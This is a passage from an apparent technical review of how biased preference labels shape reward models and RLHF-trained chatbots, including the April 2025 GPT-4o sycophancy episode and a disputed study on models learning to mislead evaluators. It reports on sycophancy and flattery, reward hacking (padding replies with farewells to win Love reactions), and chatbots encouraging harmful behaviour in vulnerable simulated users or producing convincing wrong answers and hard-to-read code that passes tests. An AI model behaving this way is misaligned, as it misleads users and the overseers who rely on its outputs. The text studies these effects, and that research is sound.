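Language is unlikely to explain the gap between the datasets, because Community Alignment's overall margin was still just +0.7% in its English conversations. Its US annotators favoured the more agreeable response to invalid factual claims by 10.1 percentage points, but favoured the less agreeable one by 14.2 points when users made contested claims about themselves. Annotators from other countries therefore cannot be the only reason that the dataset sometimes penalises agreement.

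The user's attitude also affects the preference. In Chatbot Arena, when users made valid claims, the margin in favor of the response that challenged them less was +21.8% if they seemed hostile to disagreement and +13.4% if they seemed open to it. When open users made invalid claims, the margin was −3.5%, a slight preference for the response that challenged them more. Arena users vote on their own conversations, so users who resist correction also judge the responses that correct them.

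The stakes of the subject had no consistent effect on the margin. In Chatbot Arena, it rose from 7.8% for low-stakes subjects to 16.3% for high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. A finding about bias from one group of annotators may therefore not apply to another, even when both use the same kind of label. To isolate the effect of the annotators' role, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different roles and give them the same pairs with otherwise identical instructions.

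### A proposal about the annotator's state

The stress effect that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose could make even a single annotator's choices vary. They write the probability of choosing A in a given state s as

P(A preferred to B, in state s) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

The reward model then fits the average of these probabilities across annotators' states. For example, suppose annotators choose a frank answer over a soothing one 70% of the time when rested and 40% when under strain. If a third of the labels come from strained annotators, the frank answer wins 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels scores the frank answer 0.41 higher than the soothing one, compared with 0.85 if every annotator had been rested, although no annotator's settled opinion has changed.

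Psychological strain could affect comparison labels in two ways. Workers who review disturbing content for a safety team might still be affected by it when they later compare chatbot responses, or the comparisons themselves might contain distressing material. Most public evidence of this strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less is known about people who rank ordinary responses.

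Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but they have not measured the effect. Their audit would check the output of public models for a particular style that includes early and intense emotional validation. Finding that style would not establish its cause, since other parts of training could produce it. Data on the annotators would be more direct evidence, but preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a worker saw earlier. A developer that kept worker IDs and timestamps could give people the same kinds of pairs early and late in a shift and see whether their choices change.

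## Do trained models copy, exaggerate or reduce the bias in their labels?

A reward model with unlimited data and complete flexibility would copy any bias in its labels exactly. Real reward models have neither, so their bias may be larger or smaller than the annotators'. Suppose careful judges have no preference between a bulleted list and the same content in prose, but annotators choose the list 60% of the time. A model that predicts 60% for the list has copied the bias and is calibrated to the labels. A model that predicts 75% has exaggerated the bias, and one that predicts 52% has reduced it. Both are miscalibrated on these comparisons, by 15 and 8 percentage points, although the model that predicts 52% is closest to the careful judges.

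Most studies count how often a reward model gives the list the higher score, rather than comparing probabilities, and this can make copying look like exaggeration. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring the list in every pair, and the model predicts this correctly. It then scores the list 0.41 higher in 100% of the pairs. If three annotators vote independently on each pair, the list wins the majority in only about 65% of them, so the model's higher score goes to the losing response in the other 35%.

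### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest measure of a preference for lists is the difference in average score between responses with lists and those without, but responses with lists may also be longer or more accurate, which would affect the difference too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to rewrite each response so that only one feature changes.

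The rewriting model often changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when the instructions tell it to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice. The first rewrite adds the feature and the second removes it again, or the other way round if the original already had it. They then ignore the original and compare the two rewrites:

effect of the feature = average of [r(rewrite with the feature) − r(rewrite without it)]

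Both versions have been through the rewriter, so changes such as corrected typos should cancel out.

They tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then measuring how much an initial vowel affected the score. The true effect should be close to zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. The second began with a vowel again, still had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero.

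The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score separately from the feature being tested. The method could fail if, for example, the rewriter added headings when it lengthened a response but left them out when it shortened one.

With this method, Reber and colleagues found that length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models than the simple comparison of averages had indicated. They suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of that comparison.

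### Five features in four reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the rewrite-twice method to compare reward models with people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered 100 queries for each feature, then rewrote each answer twice, once to add the feature and once to remove it. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used mostly technical questions about language processing, which call for specific answers.

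Three people judged each pair and could also answer "tie". Paid participants in the US and UK judged the pairs for four of the features, and three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness. The table shows how often the human majority and four reward models preferred the response with the feature.

| Feature | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
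| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Somewhat less often than people |

The reward models therefore favored structure as much as people did. They favored length, jargon and vagueness much more than people did, and sycophancy slightly less. Their choices differed from the human majority's on about 15% of the pairs for structure, 41% for sycophancy and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

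These disagreement rates depend partly on how one-sided the preferences are. If people and models each preferred the list in 89.5% of the pairs, they would disagree on only 19% even if their exceptions were unrelated. The low rate for structure is therefore little evidence of whether the models can tell when a list is unsuitable. For jargon, unrelated choices at the rates in the table would produce disagreement on 49% of the pairs. The models' actual disagreement with people was no lower, so they were a poor guide to which technical answers people would accept.

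The samples are small. The human rate for length works out to 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, so chance would typically move it by about 5 percentage points. The 26-point gap between people and models is too large for chance to explain, but chance may explain the smaller gap for sycophancy.

The human votes are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one split, and the average was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. Raters who chose between the two responses at random would average 75%, though this comparison is rough because raters could also choose a tie. Some of the models' disagreement with the majority on these features must come from noise in the raters' votes.

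Three proprietary chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also judged the pairs. They preferred the sycophantic response 75–85% of the time, far more often than people or the reward models did. Their preferences on length and vagueness also differed widely from people's. Nobody outside the companies can compare these preferences with the labels used to train the chatbots.

### Did the reward models exaggerate their labels?

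Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of the preferences in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

They also measured the correlation between each feature and the choices on the rewritten pairs. It averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people were slightly less likely to choose responses with more of a feature, while the model was more likely to choose them. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

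The results show that the models have preferences the raters do not share, but they are weaker evidence that the models exaggerated the bias in their labels. If jargon wins 54.4% of the time in training, a model that copies this rate scores jargon 0.18 points higher. It would then prefer the jargon version in almost every rewritten pair, unless the rewriting changed something else that mattered. The real models preferred it in fewer than half of the pairs, so they may not have overvalued jargon relative to their training labels, although they did relative to the raters.

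A direct test would compare the models' predicted probabilities on the rewritten pairs with the choices of the people who labelled the training data. That would be difficult here, because people supplied few of the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the original 81,973 pairs:

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, another reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
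| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People who rated responses for helpfulness and other qualities | 7,221 | 9% |
| People who labelled prompts and responses for safety | 6,709 | 8% |

Liu and colleagues labelled the safety pairs by applying a rule to human annotations. A refusal wins if the prompt is harmful, and a response that complies wins if the prompt is harmless. Even these labels, then, do not record a choice between two responses. The four reward models used a later version of the collection with about 77,000 pairs, so people supplied at most about 18% of its labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the preferred responses "human-chosen", but the 65.5% for structure mostly describes ArmoRM's preferences.

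Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often gave higher scores to responses from an 8-billion-parameter model than to those from 70-billion-parameter models in the same family. They suspected a rating bias and subtracted a fixed amount from the smaller model's scores when they selected the pairs. A reward model that perfectly reproduces such labels also reproduces another reward model's mistakes, which may differ from those of any human annotator.

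The four models also had influences other than the shared collection. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the two smaller models had first trained on a separate mixture of 632,000 comparisons.

### Agreement with mistaken users

An earlier test by Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 chatbot, which was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers gave it the same misconceptions they gave their crowdworkers, along with a persuasive response that agreed with the user, a correction that only said the user was wrong, and a correction that also explained why.

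The reward model preferred the agreeing response to the bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the agreeing response 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Part of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for detail. The test was unusually hard for a reward model because a related reward model helped select the agreeing responses.

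The crowdworkers, who saw only the corrections with explanations, had shown a similar decline, so the pattern is consistent with copying. Some exaggeration or reduction is still possible, because the crowdworkers in the test did not provide all the training labels.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct option highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user and measured how often the model favoured the answer that agreed with it. Ideally, the rate would be 0% when the user is wrong and 100% when the user is right.

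| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

All five models sometimes abandoned an answer they had ranked first. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B start from language models of the same family and size, but their rates of agreement with wrong users differ by 27 percentage points. The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters start from different language models but have similar training, and their rates differ by only 7 points. For this bias, the preference data and training method seem to matter more than the starting model, although three models are not enough to be sure.

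Fein and colleagues did not compare these rates with the bias in the models' training labels, so a rate of 24% could come from a model that reduced a strong bias or from one that copied a weak bias.

### Length, hedging and stated confidence

The same study found that length bias has reversed in several newer reward models. The researchers had models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems, then repeated the test with the correct solutions made more verbose, increasing their average length from about 171 to 477 words. A model with no length bias should pick the correct solution equally often in both tests. DeBERTa picked it much more often when it was verbose, but several newer models picked it less often.

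Developers trained the newer models on data they had curated to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this curation overcorrected. The models may therefore have copied labels that already favoured short answers, rather than learning less length bias than their labels contained. Either would look like a reduction in bias to someone who saw only the scores.

All five models also penalised hedging, preferring "The answer is …" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" even when the answer was wrong. When the researchers added the hedge to correct answers only, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Careful judges might reasonably prefer a direct answer when it is right, but a hedge on a wrong answer at least warns the reader that it may be wrong.

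Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested explicit statements of confidence. They took pairs of responses from the RewardBench benchmark and added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They included an instruction that the score should reflect how certain the writer was that the response was accurate or helpful.

The first test compared two copies of each response that differed only in their stated confidence. ArmoRM preferred the high-confidence copy for 97% of the better responses, where high confidence is appropriate, and for 87% of the worse ones. Tulu-2-DPO is a language model trained directly on comparisons, and its output probabilities can serve as a reward. It preferred the high-confidence copy for 60% of the better responses and 59% of the worse ones.

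They then gave low confidence to the better response in each pair and high confidence to the worse one. ArmoRM had picked the better response in 92% of the original pairs, but now did so in 41%. Tulu-2-DPO's rate fell from 75% to 64%. The size of the bias varies between models, but in ArmoRM a single added line often outweighed the difference in quality.

This bias is hard to classify as copying or exaggeration. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so the models had few or no human judgements of such scores to copy. The models may have generalised from annotators' preference for assertive writing, but the experiment does not test this. A calibration test on ordinary held-out pairs would miss the bias because those pairs would not contain confidence scores either.

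### Shortcuts

A reward model can also learn a bias when its labels are unbiased. *DynaCF* (2026) describes shortcut learning as reliance on features, such as length, formatting or confident phrasing, that predict the training labels but do not match the intended task.

Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate response, which is the longer one in 70% of the pairs, and have no preference for length itself. A model that can measure length but cannot judge accuracy predicts a 70% chance that they will choose the longer response. If a researcher then pads one of two equally accurate responses, the model still gives the padded one a 70% chance, while the annotators would presumably split evenly. The model therefore has a length bias on the padded pairs even though it is calibrated on the original ones.

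*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work that separates two reasons a model may rely on an irrelevant feature. The chosen responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with real quality. Better annotators would not remove the second cause, which can arise even when their choices are all correct.

Limited training data can also lead a model to exaggerate bias. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) showed that when data is scarce, ordinary classifiers can give too much weight to features that are only moderately predictive, which makes their predictions more lopsided than the data. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) varied the size of an image classifier's training set and found that exaggeration rose and then fell as the set grew. It was lower with very little data because the classifier had not yet learned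 the bias. If reward models behave the same way, a model could first reduce a bias, then exaggerate it, and then nearly copy it as its dataset grows.

The length of training may also matter. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that networks learn an irrelevant feature first if it is common and easier to detect than the relevant one. Developers often train reward models for only one or two passes through the data, which may be too few for the models to fully learn the relevant feature. Neither this study nor the two on classifiers tested reward models trained on text.

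More comparisons help little if an irrelevant feature accompanies quality throughout the data. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) increased the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 for each of two simulated robot tasks. Standard reward models improved slightly and then levelled off, because the extra comparisons contained the same misleading pattern. More data of the same kind can correct random errors in the weights, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that it may leave an irrelevant feature indistinguishable from a relevant one.

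A small number of biased labels can also have a large effect. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) removed format bias from a dataset, then added biased examples that made up less than 1% of the data. The resulting reward models had substantial format biases. This may be closer to copying than to exaggeration. If few of the other pairs differ in format, the added examples supply most of the evidence about format, and the favored format may win nearly all the comparisons in which formats differ.

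### Leanings inherited from the pretrained model

In the idealised analysis by Shapira and colleagues, any systematic bias in the reward comes from the labels, but Christian and colleagues show that the language model that training starts from also affects the reward.

Researchers tested ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. Each model scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". The ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 5 relationship words and no achievement words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words for Llama-based models.

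The original language models differed in the same way before any preference training. Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to achievement words, and Gemma to relationship words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, but never closed. In experiments with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data reduced the gap, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

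That number may not apply to other leanings or other models. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on the other two families after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons, but the team's training method deliberately preserves some of the starting model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

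The study has no human answers to the same questions, so it cannot show whether Llama or Gemma is closer to human preferences. The two models rank the same answers differently, so at most one can match how people would rank them. The tests also mostly used one-word answers, which are probably rare in preference data. Two reward models could therefore be equally well calibrated on ordinary comparisons and still reward different values on kinds of answers that the labels rarely cover.

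Reward models may also favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. Fein and colleagues correlated each response's reward with how much more likely the response was under one language model than under a group of others. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A reward model could learn this preference from its labels if, for example, annotators often preferred one chatbot's responses. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank responses from their own starting model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models do, and the pattern remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

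## What happens when a calibrated but biased reward is optimised?

In the flattery example, annotators choose the flattering answer in 59 of every 100 pairs and the correct one in the other 41, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly predicts these rates. But a developer who uses the model's scores to pick one answer from each pair gets the flattering one every time, because its score is always 0.35 higher.

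Training a language model on the scores changes its behaviour more gradually, because it is penalised for drifting from the base policy. Shapira and colleagues work out how far the behaviour moves as the optimisation gets stronger.

### How training reweights the responses

For each prompt, the policy that best balances reward against drift is

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the optimisation pressure. Researchers also use β for the weight of the penalty on drift, as in the formula from the summarisation project. That weight is the reciprocal of the pressure, so a weight of 0.1 corresponds to a pressure of 10.

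The formula multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), so a score lead of 0.35 multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.35β). Suppose 10% of the base policy's responses flatter the user and the rest correct the mistake, giving odds of 1 to 9. The table shows the share of flattering responses after optimisation. For comparison, it includes the shares for labels from careful judges, who prefer the correction 70% of the time, and for those same labels after a fault flips 20% of them.

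| Pressure β | Biased labels | Careful judges' labels | Careful judges' labels, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 39% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 10 | 79% | 0.002% | 0.08% |

Random errors make flattery decline more slowly, while the shared bias makes it grow. The reward model in the "Biased labels" column is the same in every row, and its predictions about single comparisons stay exactly right. The figures also hold if scores vary within each group, as long as they vary around the group's average in the same way in both groups.

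Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. An overconfident reward model with doubled scores would therefore reach 79% at β = 5. Rescaling its scores to restore calibration would make flattery grow more slowly as β increases, but would not reverse the growth.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set the weight on the penalty for drifting from the base policy between 0.01 and 0.1. The optimisation pressure is the inverse of this weight, so it ranges from 10 to 100. In their example, people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, and the base policy produces both equally often. The trained policy produces the preferred response 80% of the time at a pressure of 1, which matches the population, and 99.9999% of the time at a pressure of 10.

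These figures describe the ideal end point of training. Real runs have limited computing power and only approximate it, so the 79% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any particular chatbot.

Amplification can also be useful. If the minority's choices are mostly mistakes, Slocum and colleagues note, favouring the majority's choice filters them out. They also propose a training method that lets developers control the variety of responses separately from the pull towards the base policy. At one setting, the output matches the population's preferences, apart from the base policy's influence. In the flattery example, starting from an even split, the model would then flatter 59% of the time, instead of the 97% reached at a pressure of 10. This would stop the amplification but leave the original bias. In their experiments, quality began to fall when they pushed variety too far,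 and a middle setting worked best.

### Which behaviours grow

Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers any behaviour that a researcher can measure in a response. Let g be 1 if a response flatters and 0 if it does not, so that the average of g is the share of flattering responses. Then

share after optimisation − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Optimisation makes flattery more common if and only if the base policy's flattering responses have higher weights e^(βr), on average, than its other responses. This is equivalent to a positive covariance between flattery and the weight over the base policy's responses. The same holds for bulleted lists, long answers or correct dates, so a reward can increase a good behaviour and a bad one at once.

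For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base policy's share of flattering responses, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base policy almost never flatters. If only one base response in 1,000 did so, a pressure of 10 would raise the share to about 3%, compared with 79% from a start of 10%.

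The base policy's initial probabilities can affect the optimised policy as much as the reward does. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes an extreme case called preference collapse. If the base policy gives nearly all its probability to one of two responses, the optimised policy can do the same, and so almost never produce the response that a sizeable minority prefers, even though the reward model's probabilities are moderate.

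Under mild optimisation, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r) (Theorem 2). With two kinds of response, this is β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap between them. In the flattery example, the approximation gives a rise of 3.2 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact figure of 3.6. The reward gap depends on the annotators' choices (Theorem 4), so a bias in the labels directly changes behaviour.

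Under strong optimisation, a group's average score can be a poor guide to whether its share of responses will grow. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of flattering responses score 0 and the other 1% are so charming that they score 3. Flattering responses then average only 0.03. If they start as 10% of all responses, their share falls to 5% at an optimisation pressure (β) of 1, but then climbs to 7% at 2, 31% at 3 and 96% at 5. Optimisation weights each response by e^(βr), where r is its score, so as β rises the few charming responses eventually outweigh all the others.

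Shapira and colleagues construct a similar case in which sycophancy rises at first, but rare, excellent corrections reverse the rise as optimisation strengthens. A developer who tested only a lightly optimised model could therefore overestimate or underestimate how biased a strongly optimised one would be. Strong optimisation depends most on the highest scores, where Bai and colleagues found their reward models less accurate.

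### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N selection has no β, and its pressure comes from the number of draws. Theorem 3 gives the change as

share after selection − share before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the proportion of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the response in question. A response wins only if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). With 16 draws, a response at the median has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of beating the other 15, while one at the 99th percentile has an 86% chance.

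If every flattering response scores 0.35 above every correction, selection returns a flattering response whenever the draws include one. With N draws, the share of selected responses that are flattering is then 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for 4 draws and 81% for 16. A lead of 0.01 would give the same result, even though it would mean that labellers preferred the flattering response in only 50.25% of comparisons.

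Best-of-N magnifies a small bias most when little else separates the responses. In practice, scores vary within each group, which limits the effect. For example, if the scores of flattering and correcting responses are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages differ by 0.35, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises the share of flattery from 10% to only about 17%.

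### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts how behaviour changes. They began with the scored responses described earlier, in which agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and hesitantly suggests that it can. Agreement scored higher slightly more often when the user asked "Are you sure?", and about equally often with all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

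The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different language model. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. Some match was expected, because they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the responses. But they had measured the tilt on responses from other language models that were explicitly instructed to agree or correct, and this test shows that it carries over to responses written without those instructions.

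On most prompts the bias was towards correction, so more optimisation would reduce sycophancy there. The overall effect on a chatbot depends on how often each kind of prompt comes up and how large the gaps are. Some of the prompts are poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no mistaken belief to correct.

The researchers also found that a public language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because the comparison does not separate the effect of the reward gap from the effects of the rest of the training.

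The experiments measured public reward models but not the labels used to train them, so they don't show whether the bias came from annotators or whether the reward models were calibrated on these prompts.

### Why the same annotators may approve

Developers often check an optimised model by asking people to compare its responses with those of the base policy. In the flattery example, annotators with the original bias would judge the optimised model to be better even though it is worse. At a pressure of 10, they would prefer its response about 56% of the time, while careful judges would prefer it only about 36% of the time.

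Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards learned from users' judgements of answers to their own prompts are more sycophantic than rewards learned from independent annotators' labels, because a user with a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this, but chatbot companies do collect such judgements from users.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta to predict whether a user would add a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to a chatbot's reply. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from real users. This shows that the model could rank the versions well, but not that its probabilities were calibrated. The researchers had raised the share of replies with a Love reaction to 10% in the training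 data, from about 0.1% in real use.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying the weight on the Love score while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, compared with no Love weight, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 by 28%. The reward model had correctly predicted the direction of the change. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly".

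Optimising too strongly for the Love score led the chatbot to add farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left Love reactions at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a farewell is a good predictor of a Love reaction in ordinary conversations, and the reward model had probably learned this pattern. But adding a farewell to every reply does not make the replies better.

A bias can be small on average and still have a large effect on some users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. This may be harder in practice, because the simulated users'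 background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The training also used the ratings directly, without a reward model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

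OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI thought this feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

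Changing the weights on two rewards can change which behaviour training favours, even if neither reward changes. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 higher than flattery, and user feedback scores flattery 1.0 higher than a correction. With weights of 80% on the primary signal and 20% on user feedback, the correction leads by 0.2. With weights of 60% and 40%, flattery leads by 0.1, and further training makes it more common. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

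The checks before release resembled the misleading comparison in the flattery example. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

The two accounts suggest that user feedback contributed but do not isolate its effect. OpenAI did not say how much each change mattered, how it turned the ratings into a reward or whether that reward was calibrated. Other changes involved memory and fresher data, and the company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Thumbs ratings also differ from comparison labels because the user judges one response without seeing an alternative. The episode is therefore good evidence that a change in rewards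 can make a deployed model more sycophantic, but weak evidence about comparison labels.

### Can optimisation teach models to mislead their evaluators?

An earlier experiment seemed to show a more serious effect, that training a model made people worse at spotting its errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, they used one reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on people's judgements of arguments for an answer. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests.

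The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers about stories and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program. After training, people approved the outputs more often, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
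| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

The result became a common example of misalignment arising from ordinary training, but a later check of the code cast doubt on that interpretation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the stories at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but not for agreeing with the text. In the terms of Theorem 1, the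 reward could covary with persuasiveness but hardly with correctness.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but other differences between the setups also affected the original result.

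*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who lack the time to read it. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, since annotators of ordinary preference data often do not check facts. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention these limits.

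Both sides accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading answers, and Carroll also co-wrote the study with simulated users. They disagree about how often this happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so their work does not show whether a model trained with the full stories would still make its remaining errors harder for people to spot.

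## Which tests can reveal a bias that calibration hides?

No test can expose a bias if it scores the model on labels that share the bias. In the flattery example, annotators choose the correct response 41% of the time, while careful judges would choose it 70% of the time. Testing on more pairs labeled by these annotators makes the estimate of 41% more precise but doesn't move it toward 70%. The typical error in that estimate falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 pairs to about half a point with 10,000.

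Checking whether annotators agree with one another doesn't reveal a bias they share either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that quality control based on agreement does not remove such a bias and can even favour it. Two careful judges who independently choose the correct response 70% of the time would agree on 58% of the pairs, while two who independently choose the more flattering response 90% of the time would agree on 82%.

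Tests on the same labels can find errors that the model introduced, but finding a bias in the labels themselves requires outside information.

### Testing one slice at a time

A slice is a subset of comparisons that share a feature, such as those in which response A is longer. In the earlier length example, where a model predicted 70% for every pair, measuring calibration in each slice exposed an error of 10 percentage points in both. Whether the model ought to change depends on what careful judges would choose, which the test does not measure. Suppose they would choose A 70% of the time in both slices:

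| Slice | Annotators choose A | Careful judges choose A | Original model | Model corrected in each slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer | 80% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| A is shorter | 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% |

The original model fails the slice test because it has not learned the annotators' bias towards length. A developer who corrects it until it passes gives it that bias. The test results would be the same if the longer responses really were more useful and careful judges also chose A 80% and 60% of the time, but in that case the correction would improve the model.

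A developer who checks only a few slices may miss the one where the model is wrong. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore proposed testing a large collection of overlapping groups. They call a predictor multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated on every group in the collection. Loosely, for every group S and every predicted value v,

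|v − average true probability among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

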